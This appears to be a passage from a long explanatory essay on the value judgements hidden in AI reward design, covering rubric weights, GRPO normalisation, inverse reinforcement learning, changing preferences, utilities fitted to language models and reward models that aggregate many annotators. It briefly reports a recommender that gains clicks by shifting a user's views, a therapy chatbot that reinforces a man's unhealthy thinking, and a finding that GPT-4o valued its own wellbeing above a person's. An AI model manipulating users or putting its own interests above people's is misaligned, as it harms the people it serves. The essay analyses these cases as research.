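They then gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With their training method, accuracy on problems from a difficult maths competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers that ran too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The conditional rule thus prioritised correctness in a way that moderate changes to the weights had not. This choice is mostly an engineering matter, because the main drawback of long answers is the extra computing time. If the two rewards were for helpfulness and honesty, the same gap between the stated weight and the resulting behaviour would matter much more.

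### Points in a rubric

Developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached, to assess answers on tasks such as giving medical advice. A program can't check these answers as it can the answer to a maths problem, so a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns its judgements into a score or a training reward.

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has about 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), physicians write the criteria, and each is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour.

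Rubric points are exchange rates too. Suppose a rubric for a man with chest pain gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 5 for explaining the possible causes. An answer that only tells him to call an ambulance scores 10 out of 20. So does one that asks when the pain began and explains the causes but never mentions an ambulance. The doctor who wrote the rubric may have chosen 10 because it was the highest number available, without meaning that the other two criteria could make up for leaving out the ambulance.

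Seemingly minor details of the formula can matter as much as the points. HealthBench averages the scores for all conversations and then limits the average to between 0 and 1. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a similar test, applies the limits to each case before averaging. Suppose one chatbot scores 0.9 in one case and −0.5 in another, where it gave dangerous advice, and a second chatbot scores 0.5 and 0.1. The first method gives averages of 0.2 and 0.3, so the second chatbot wins. The second method replaces −0.5 with 0 and gives 0.45 and 0.3, so the first chatbot wins. The choice of when to apply the limits therefore determines whether dangerous advice can lower a chatbot's average more than useless advice does.

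Other differences between formulas are harmless. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward that gives credit for avoiding bad behaviour, while other formulas subtract points for it. Under both methods, an answer that avoids a 5-point fault scores 5 points more than an otherwise identical answer that commits it. For any one question, the two methods therefore rank all possible answers in the same order, provided neither cuts off negative scores.

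Automated systems and designers, as well as physicians, can set the points. In *LiveMedBench*, an automated system assigns them and reserves the extreme values for life-critical details. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write each criterion, give it a weight and label it as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the designers set the relative weight of strict rules and broader principles as a training setting.

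*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) justifies its points by stating that the weights reflect clinical importance. That tells a doctor what to consider, but not whether a missed allergy should carry twice the penalty of a muddled explanation or ten times the penalty. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the supporting evidence, and two more settled disputes. The weights reflect the potential harm of an error as well as its clinical importance, and everyone involved in writing, reviewing or settling disputes declared conflicts of interest.

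This is a good way to settle medical facts, such as how dangerous a missed symptom is. It is less suited to deciding how much a patient's comfort or wish for frankness should count against thoroughness, because patients have as much standing on that question as doctors. Rubric points usually combine both kinds of judgement in one number.

Giving every criterion the same weight is still a choice about how much each one matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) compares this common practice with weights based on a language model's judgements of which criteria matter more. Training with the new weights raised a small model's win rate on a standard chatbot test by about 41%, compared with about 14% for equal weights, so the choice of weights had a large effect on the finished model. The paper acknowledges, however, that the language model judging importance may lack the necessary knowledge in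 fields such as healthcare.

Weighting criteria equally does not give them equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score how confident they are that an answer meets each criterion. The paper defines a criterion's "reward gain" as the average difference in score between answers that meet it and answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its reward gain. If a judge on average scores clear answers 20 points higher than unclear ones for clarity, but safe answers only 5 points higher than unsafe ones for safety, clarity has four times the influence of safety under equal weights.

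Fan and colleagues tried to solve this by rescaling the scores to equalise the gains, using the correct verdict on every criterion to work out the scales. On one dataset, the share of groups of answers that the scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a narrow set of scores also magnifies the judge's errors. They propose capping extreme differences between scores instead, which is a sensible engineering solution. However, they define a correct ranking as one that puts answers meeting more criteria first. That definition assumes that all the criteria matter equally, so we can't use their accuracy figures to judge whether the criteria should matter equally.

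How the criteria are divided also affects the results. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) took medical criteria that each combined several requirements and split them into separate criteria. Regrading the same answers shifted scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations. The ranking of the six models tested stayed the same, but training is more sensitive to such changes because it compares different answers to the same question. If each part keeps the original points, splitting one criterion into three can triple its influence on which answer scores highest.

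### When the optimiser changes the objective

Even after a designer has chosen the reward, the training method can change what the model is trained to maximise. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular method for language models. The model answers each prompt several times, and a checker gives each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

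Subtracting the average doesn't change the objective, but dividing by the standard deviation does. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so the division gives each prompt a weight of

1/√(p(1 − p)).

The weight is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias", because very easy and very hard questions count for more than those in between.

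Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identify the objectives behind several methods. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, maximises the average of p over all the prompts. GRPO approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose rate of change is exactly the weight above. A method that trains only on the model's correct answers approximately maximises the average of log p. The table shows how much each objective rises when the pass rate on one prompt goes up by one percentage point:

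| Objective | From 1% to 2% | From 50% to 51% | From 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| log p | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

These objectives can rank models differently. Suppose one model answers 70% of common medical questions correctly but only 1% of questions about a rare disease, while another answers 60% and 6% correctly. If the two kinds of question count equally, the first model has the higher average pass rate, 35.5% against 33%, but the second scores higher on GRPO's objective, with a total of 2.27 against 2.18.

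Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to the plain pass rate. They also point out that the choice may not matter, because a model that could answer every question correctly would be best on all of the objectives. The objectives would then differ only in how training reached that point. This argument is weaker when a model can't answer every question correctly and improving on one kind of question makes it worse at another.

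Choosing an objective for a set of maths exercises is mainly an engineering matter, because nobody is wronged if the model neglects one exercise. If the prompts come from patients with different diseases or speakers of different languages, the choice also raises a question of fairness, because it affects who gets good answers. GRPO's division would be an odd way to settle that question, since it gives as much extra weight to people whose prompts the model almost always answers well as to people whose prompts it almost always answers badly.

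The tenfold weight also requires very large groups. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the exact result for groups of any size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight answers and a pass rate of 1%, this happens about 92% of the time. For groups of this size, their formula gives an average weight of about 2.6 instead of 10 at a 1% pass rate, and about 1.9 at a 50% pass rate.

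Bay and Yearick also applied their results to 215,608 maths problems with known pass rates. In very large groups, the division would increase the share of the training signal that comes from problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90%, from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, that share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Even so, the quarter of problems that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulated model learned each problem separately, so progress on one could never worsen performance on another, as it can in a real language model.

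The method isn't fully neutral even without the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends leaving the division out, in a version called Dr. GRPO. But *DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO is still biased because it weights questions by p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The weight is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%.

Both claims can be right, because they concern different quantities. Without the division, every percentage point of improvement counts equally, but the model gets much less training signal from a question it nearly always fails. Dividing by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, would roughly even out the signal but would count some percentage points far more than others. A designer who wants to treat all questions equally has to decide whether to equalize the value of each percentage point or the training signal from each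 question. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves that every rule for sampling prompts also helps define the objective that GRPO optimizes.

GRPO also divides by the length of each answer, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that wrong answers became substantially shorter when it removed both divisions. Dividing by length is simply an engineering fault, because nobody wants a model's wrong answers to be longer.

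Normalisation can also erase differences between answers when there are several rewards. Liu and colleagues consider groups of two answers with two pass/fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO normalises their scores to −0.71 and 0.71. The normalised scores are the same if the second answer passes both, so the model gets no more reinforcement for passing two tests than for passing one.

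Another problem is that when rewards are on different scales, one can influence training much more than the others. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a reward between 0 and 1 with one on a different scale, and found that one had roughly ten times the other's influence on training. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the quantity that sets the size of the training signal, purely because its numbers are larger.

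The remedy in *GDPO* and *Two is better than one* is to normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them up. This removes the accidental effect of the scales, but it introduces an exchange rate that depends on which answers happen to be in the group. Suppose a group has two answers, one scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.50 for safety, and the other scoring 0.3 and 0.51. After normalisation, the first gets 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for safety, and the second gets the reverse. With equal weights they tie, so a difference of 0.01 in safety has cancelled out a difference of 0.6 in helpfulness.

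If the second answer's safety had been 0.9, the result would have been the same. *Two is better than one* sets both weights to 0.5 on empirical grounds, which is reasonable for two signals that are only meant to improve reasoning. With helpfulness and safety, the trade-off would change from one group of answers to the next, even though equal weights would look like an even balance.

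## Inferring what someone values from their choices

A designer who would rather not choose weights can try to infer them from the choices of the people a system serves. Suppose a driver regularly pays a $3 toll to save ten minutes but never pays $6. Her choices imply that ten minutes is worth between $3 and $6 to her, so the designer doesn't have to decide the value of her time. This seems to secure neutrality in use, because the designer supplies only a way of measuring the driver's own values.

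Inverse reinforcement learning generalises this idea. It starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. An early algorithm, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A system that has learned the driver's reward function can plan routes in a city she has never visited, where it has no behaviour of hers to copy.

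Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, but this is often harmless or can be resolved by observing more choices. Doubling every reward doesn't change which choice is best, and if we don't know how the driver feels about gravel roads, we can wait to see what she does when she comes to one. A harder problem is that we have to assume she chooses well. If she pays the toll only because she overestimates the traffic on the free road, her $3 is a poor guide to the value of her time.

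### Separating wants from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which is everything that turns her rewards into behaviour, including her skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

Suppose a chess player can choose between a move that wins the game and one that loses it, and she plays the losing move. At least three explanations fit:

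| What she wants | How she chooses | Her move |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks for the best move but overlooks a bishop | The losing move |
| To lose | Looks for the best way to lose and sees everything | The losing move |
| Nothing in particular | Always advances her queen in such positions | The losing move |

Watching more games seems to help. If she wins nine games in ten, she presumably wants to win. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that an opposite explanation always fits equally well. Write R for her reward function, p for her planner, and p(R) for the way she plays as a result. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

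−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A player who wants to lose but chooses her moves as if she wanted to win plays exactly like a player who wants to win and sometimes blunders. An observer couldn't tell them apart, even knowing what each would do in every possible position. Any reward function fits her behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and makes the moves she makes.

We can't identify the player's goal by choosing the simplest explanation of her moves. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity doesn't favour the explanation that she wants to win. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. For example, we could suppose that she gets 1 point for whatever move she makes and always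 takes the move with the most points, which would mean that she never makes a mistake.

The sensible explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify which mistakes she makes and when. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language, but they give only informal arguments that the sensible explanation is more complex.

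Yet a spectator at the tournament would be sure that the player blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. Even if we asked the player what she wanted, we would have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wanted.

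In chess, the assumptions are hardly controversial, because ruling out players who want to lose and are terrible at it doesn't impose anyone's values on anyone else. The result matters more when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose a system watches someone take the certain 100 million in Allais's first choice and the riskier option in his second. If the system treats this pattern as an error, it may infer utilities that favour the gamble in the first choice and take that gamble on their behalf. If it treats the pattern as an attitude to risk, as Buchak would, it will take the certain 100 million.

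In a study mentioned by Armstrong and Mindermann, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to Allais's problem was rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A designer who decides how the system should interpret such choices takes a side in that dispute, even if every number comes from the person's own behaviour.

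### Treating mistakes as noise

Many systems that learn from human choices assume that people's mistakes are random. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common model of this kind is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility multiplied by a number β. For a choice between A and B, this gives

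P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)])).

If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, she picks the better option more reliably. When β is 1, she picks it about 73% of the time if the utility gap is 1, and about 88% of the time if the gap is 2.

The model therefore infers the size of a preference from how consistently a person chooses, which can be misleading. Suppose someone picks a seaside holiday over a mountain holiday 73% of the time, and picks $101 over $100 99% of the time. With β set to 1 in both cases, the model puts the gap between the holidays at 1 and the gap between the sums of money at about 4.6. Yet an extra dollar is unlikely to matter more to her than where she spends her holiday. And if she chose each holiday half the time, the model would treat them as equal, even if she couldn't rank them.

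People also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a student would rather study than watch television, with a utility gap of 2, but she watches television instead every evening for a month. If her mistakes were random, each would have a probability of about 12%, and thirty in a row would be practically impossible. Fitting the model to her choices will therefore produce a higher utility for television than for studying.

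Engineers can add known biases such as procrastination to the model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the model may still omit important ones. A system could instead learn people's biases along with their preferences. But unless the engineers restrict the kinds of mistakes it considers, it faces the same problem as the observer of the chess player.

Similar problems arise when people judge behaviour instead of producing it. Developers often train a system by showing someone two short clips of its behaviour and asking which is better. To learn from her answers, they need a model of how she compares the clips. One common model assumes she compares the total reward in each clip. Another assumes she compares regret, or how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best available ones.

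Suppose a self-driving car is behind a slow lorry on a bend. Overtaking saves time worth 1 point but has a 1% chance of causing a crash, which costs 1,000 points. Overtaking is therefore worth 1 − 10 = −9 on average, and waiting is worth 0. In one clip the car overtakes and gets away with it, while in the other it waits:

| Clip | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes safely | 1 | 9 |
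| Waits | 0 | 0 |

Someone who compares total reward will prefer the clip in which the car overtakes, while someone who compares regret will prefer the one in which it waits.

If the designer assumes the wrong model, the system learns the wrong values. Suppose the viewer compares regret and prefers waiting, but the designer assumes she compares total reward. Neither clip contains a crash, so the system has to find another explanation, such as that she dislikes overtaking in itself. To account for a difference of 9 points, it would need a penalty of 10 for overtaking. If it later also learns the penalty for a crash, it will count the risk twice. It won't overtake even on a straight road where the chance of a crash is one in 10,000, although she would want it to.

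The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the viewer looks only at results and prefers the clip in which the car overtakes, but the designer assumes that she compares regret. The system will infer that overtaking on the bend was the better decision. That could be true only if the crash penalty were less than 100 points, so the system will learn a penalty less than a tenth of the real one.

Neither model is right for every viewer. If a robot earns points only by reaching a door, a clip of it walking towards the door may have the same total reward as a clip of it walking away, but most people would prefer the first. Comparing regret explains this preference, but it requires the viewer to know what the robot should have done, which is less plausible if she is watching a robot perform surgery. Experiments could help to show how people actually judge clips, but a designer who hasn't tested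 the model is guessing how much risk the viewer will accept.

### Values that change

Even a perfect model of someone's choices would describe her values only at the time she chose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for cases in which a person's values change, sometimes because of what an AI system does.

They call their model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An action can change the state of the world, as in the standard model, but it can also change the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. A transition function gives the probability that an action taken in state s and cognitive state θ leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′.

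A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward according to R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out not wanting to see them, and each showing is worth −100 to him. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further showing is then worth 100 to him. Suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0 and there are ten steps:

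| Whose view counts | Always showing them | Never showing them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 0 |

To say which policy is best, a designer has to choose a row or combine Bob's views in some other way. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is a normative choice. Recording Bob's cognitive state doesn't avoid it, although a similar addition helped the cooking robot vary its meals. The record would show which view Bob holds now, but not which of his views should count.

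Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can change our minds about whose view counts. We might think the conspiracy theorist's view obviously doesn't count. If the system instead gives piano lessons to a child who hates the first one and loves the rest, many people would side with the later self. The judgements differ because of what we think of piano lessons and conspiracy theories, which isn't part of the mathematics.

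This choice is implicit in existing methods. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time counts whatever view Bob has when he clicks (the last row of the table), so it can gain clicks by changing his view. A system trained on a fixed model of his earlier judgements may count only his original view. This can prevent changes he would have welcomed, even though it seems safer. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when the system learned his preferences.

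Ignoring views that result from manipulation is not enough either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life. An assistant that could motivate him to write would have to act on either his ambition or his later regret, and neither comes from deception.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each objective either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was the only optimal behaviour in many settings. They still think acceptable assistants may be possible, since people often help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which of the friend's wishes count. That seems reasonable, but a friend who does this is using her own judgement about what is good for the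 person. An assistant would need to get such a judgement from its designers or its training.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning someone's preferences would not be enough even if those preferences never changed. They criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI alignment, which treats human values as preferences, rationality as maximising the satisfaction of those preferences, and alignment as satisfying the preferences of one or more people.

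Their argument starts from the claim that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Suppose a woman drafts two letters of condolence and sends the shorter one because she thinks it is more tactful. Her choice is consistent with valuing tact, brevity or her own time. If she learned that the widow would have been grateful for more memories of her husband, she would come to prefer the longer letter because she still values tact.

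Words such as "tactful", "cruel" and "dignified" both describe an act and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a bare ranking of options loses this content. It also doesn't show any difficulty a person had comparing her values. Some preferences may not exist before someone asks about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate.

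Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For a general assistant, they recommend aiming for the standards of a good assistant, and giving everyone affected a say in those standards. The standards might require honesty, for example, even with a user who prefers flattery.

Defenders of preference-based methods can reasonably reply that choices are the best evidence of values, even if values don't consist of preferences. A developer can have people compare many letters to different widows until brevity no longer explains their choices, and can give them facts and time to reflect before they choose. A reward model that learns from written text as well as choices may also learn a concept of tact. Standards, too, often conflict. If a good assistant is both honest and kind, someone has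 to decide how it should answer a dying man who asks whether his novel is any good. Asking people to choose between possible answers seems less presumptuous than letting a committee decide.

This reply is a convincing defence of collecting preferences. It doesn't show that a system should do whatever people prefer, because the defender has already chosen to trust informed and reflective preferences over others. That choice seems sensible, but it requires a view about which facts are relevant and what counts as good reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative also requires value judgements, though a public standard for assistants would at least give people something to object to.

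### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have also used choices to study what language models value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They described the options as observations about the world, asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

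They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. In their Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)]/√[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ converts the gap between the averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random, as Mazeika and colleagues report in a later version. More capable models generally had more consistent preferences, and their utilities for lotteries came closer to the averages that expected utility theory requires.

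The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and a and b are numbers specific to that good. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, later used a similar method.

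These rates depend heavily on the curve. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, but b is 2.3 higher for the second. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, saving one person in the second country then has the same utility as saving ten in the first. If a were 0.5 for both, the same gap would imply a rate of about 100 to 1. A low value of a means that the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, so even a slight preference for one country can produce an extreme exchange rate.

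The wording of the prompt can also affect which option a model chooses. News that rescuers saved 500 people from a flood also implies that there was a flood, which is more surprising in some places than in others. A model might prefer one piece of news for that reason, even if it values everyone's life equally.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities changed when they altered the language, punctuation, phrasing or labels. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated in GPT-4o and a smaller model. But a high correlation across many outcomes doesn't guarantee stable exchange rates. If *a* is 1, narrowing the gap between two countries from 2.3 to 0.5 would reduce the exchange rate from 10:1 to less than 2:1, and might hardly affect the correlation.

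They also had to interpret answers that depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, regardless of order. Mazeika and colleagues treat always picking the first option as a way of expressing indifference, so they average the answers from both orders. This greatly improves the predictions for many models. But changes of thousands of dollars are too large for a small-improvement test, so they can't show whether the model finds the options equally good or has no ranking of them.

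The chess player's problem also arises here. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. We could treat the denial as its real view and the pattern of choices as a bias, or the choices as its real view and the denial as a habit from training. The fitted utilities describe the choices well under either interpretation.

Other research also supports caution. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated a study in which OpenAI models answered trolley problems, and also tested four versions of the prompts. It found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points and concluded that no version gives privileged access to a model's underlying disposition. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) found that survey-based studies of language models' cultural values often don't systematically check whether their results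 are robust.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities predict anything beyond the choices themselves. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted held-back choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

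| What changed in the prompt | Result, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | The high-ranked side won 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | The side with the appeal won 76.8% |
| A harmful cause instead of no stated cause | The side with the harmful cause won 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance. The other two results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference, so the promised outcomes apparently didn't work as incentives. The rankings may still influence other behaviour. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for any charity and still recommend her favourite one to a friend. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, in which Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had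 mixed or no effects on task performance.

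## Combining many people's preferences into one reward

Most AI systems serve many people who want different things, but a reward function gives each output a single number. Even a designer who knew every user's utilities exactly would have to combine them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't help with this, because it defines each person's utilities on a separate scale.

### Adding one person's utilities to another's

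Suppose Ann and Bo share an office assistant that can have only one setting, X or Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bo | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum if we multiply Bo's utilities by ten | 1 | 8 |

Multiplying Bo's utilities by ten changes none of his preferences, even between lotteries, but it makes Y the better setting.

We could give each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. X and Y then tie. But this assumes that Ann and Bo have equally much at stake, which is wrong if Ann needs X to do her job and Bo just likes the look of Y. This method also makes the result depend on which other settings exist. If there is a third setting, Z, that Ann thinks is terrible and Bo thinks is as bad as X, Ann's utilities might become 1 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0 for Z. Y would then win by 1.9 to 1, although neither person has changed their mind about X and Y.

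To add the numbers, somebody has to judge how much X matters to Ann compared with how much Y matters to Bo. Philosophers and economists call this an interpersonal comparison. People make such comparisons when they give up a seat to someone who looks exhausted, but the judgement isn't contained in either person's preferences.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group that meets three conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

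- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's own preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility function then has the form

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

If the group also prefers any lottery that some members prefer and nobody opposes, we can take all the weights to be positive.

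The proof starts from the third condition, which implies that the group's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. If we toss a coin to choose between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same holds for the group. The function from the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Anyone persuaded by Diamond's coin-toss case will reject the second condition, because it requires the group to satisfy independence.

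Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. With weights of 1 and 1, Ann and Bo's office should choose X, and with weights of 1 and 10 it should choose Y. Even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone has compared Ann's and Bo's utility scales, because multiplying Bo's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves the group's ranking unchanged.

Harsanyi regarded his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in it only represent preferences, so their sum need not be a sum of wellbeing. Suppose we could measure wellbeing, and people were cautious about risking it, so that each person's utility was the square root of their wellbeing. One policy gives Ann 25 units of wellbeing and Bo none, while another gives them 9 each. The first has the higher total wellbeing, 25 against 18, but the second has the higher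 sum of utilities, 6 against 5. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that preferences over lotteries are the best measure of wellbeing we have, which may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers of language models rarely ask anyone for utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show annotators two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model to the answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann model with β set to 1, now applied to a crowd:

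P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])),

where r is the reward. Training looks for the rewards that make the total of

log(1 + exp(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]))

over all the comparisons as small as possible. If 60% of annotators choose A over B, and there are no other responses, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The gap would be the same if every annotator were unsure and picked A 60% of the time. The method therefore treats firm disagreement between two groups like one person's uncertainty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that people share an intuition which developers can recover by asking enough of them. This assumption is reasonable when annotators disagree because some of them made arithmetic errors, but much less so when they disagree about jokes about religion.

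The next stage of training can greatly magnify a small gap. Developers train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each response by exp(t × r), where r is the response's reward and t is larger when the developers allow more movement. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. With t at 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of annotators who prefer it. With t at 10, A becomes about 58 times as likely as B, so the 40% who prefer B almost never get it.

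### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when annotators differ in ways the data doesn't record, which they call hidden context. If the data is unlimited, pairs of outputs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give any output any score, then the fitted rewards rank outputs by a voting rule called Borda count. An output's Borda count is its average win rate against the other outputs.

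When the rewards fit the data best, the average win rate they predict for each output equals its actual average win rate. Outputs with higher rewards always have higher predicted averages, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the actual win rates.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each output wins, and the rewards that fit best if we set C's reward at 0:

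| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of win rates | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other options, but B gets the highest reward. The formula predicts from these rewards that people will prefer B to A about 58% of the time, but only 40% of them do.

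Choosing B is defensible because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and mention the usual complaint that it rewards blandness. Which option is better depends on how strongly annotators feel, which their comparisons don't record. B is better if the 60% would barely mind getting it and the 40% hate A, but A is better if the 60% love it and the 40% hardly care.

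But if we leave C out of the data, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher reward, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Everyone ranks C immediately below B, so C might be a clumsier draft of the same answer. A developer would then train the model towards B if it happened to produce both drafts, but towards A if it produced only the better one.

Near-duplicates of this kind are common, because language models often express one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The designer has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as close. The remedy's guarantee also assumes that annotators split almost evenly between nearly identical responses, so it doesn't cover a draft that everyone can tell is slightly worse. In the example, B would still rank first even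 if B and C each had half the weight of A.

Many developers replace the annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the rewards. This can also change the winner, even though it looks like data cleaning. It turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A now gets the highest reward.

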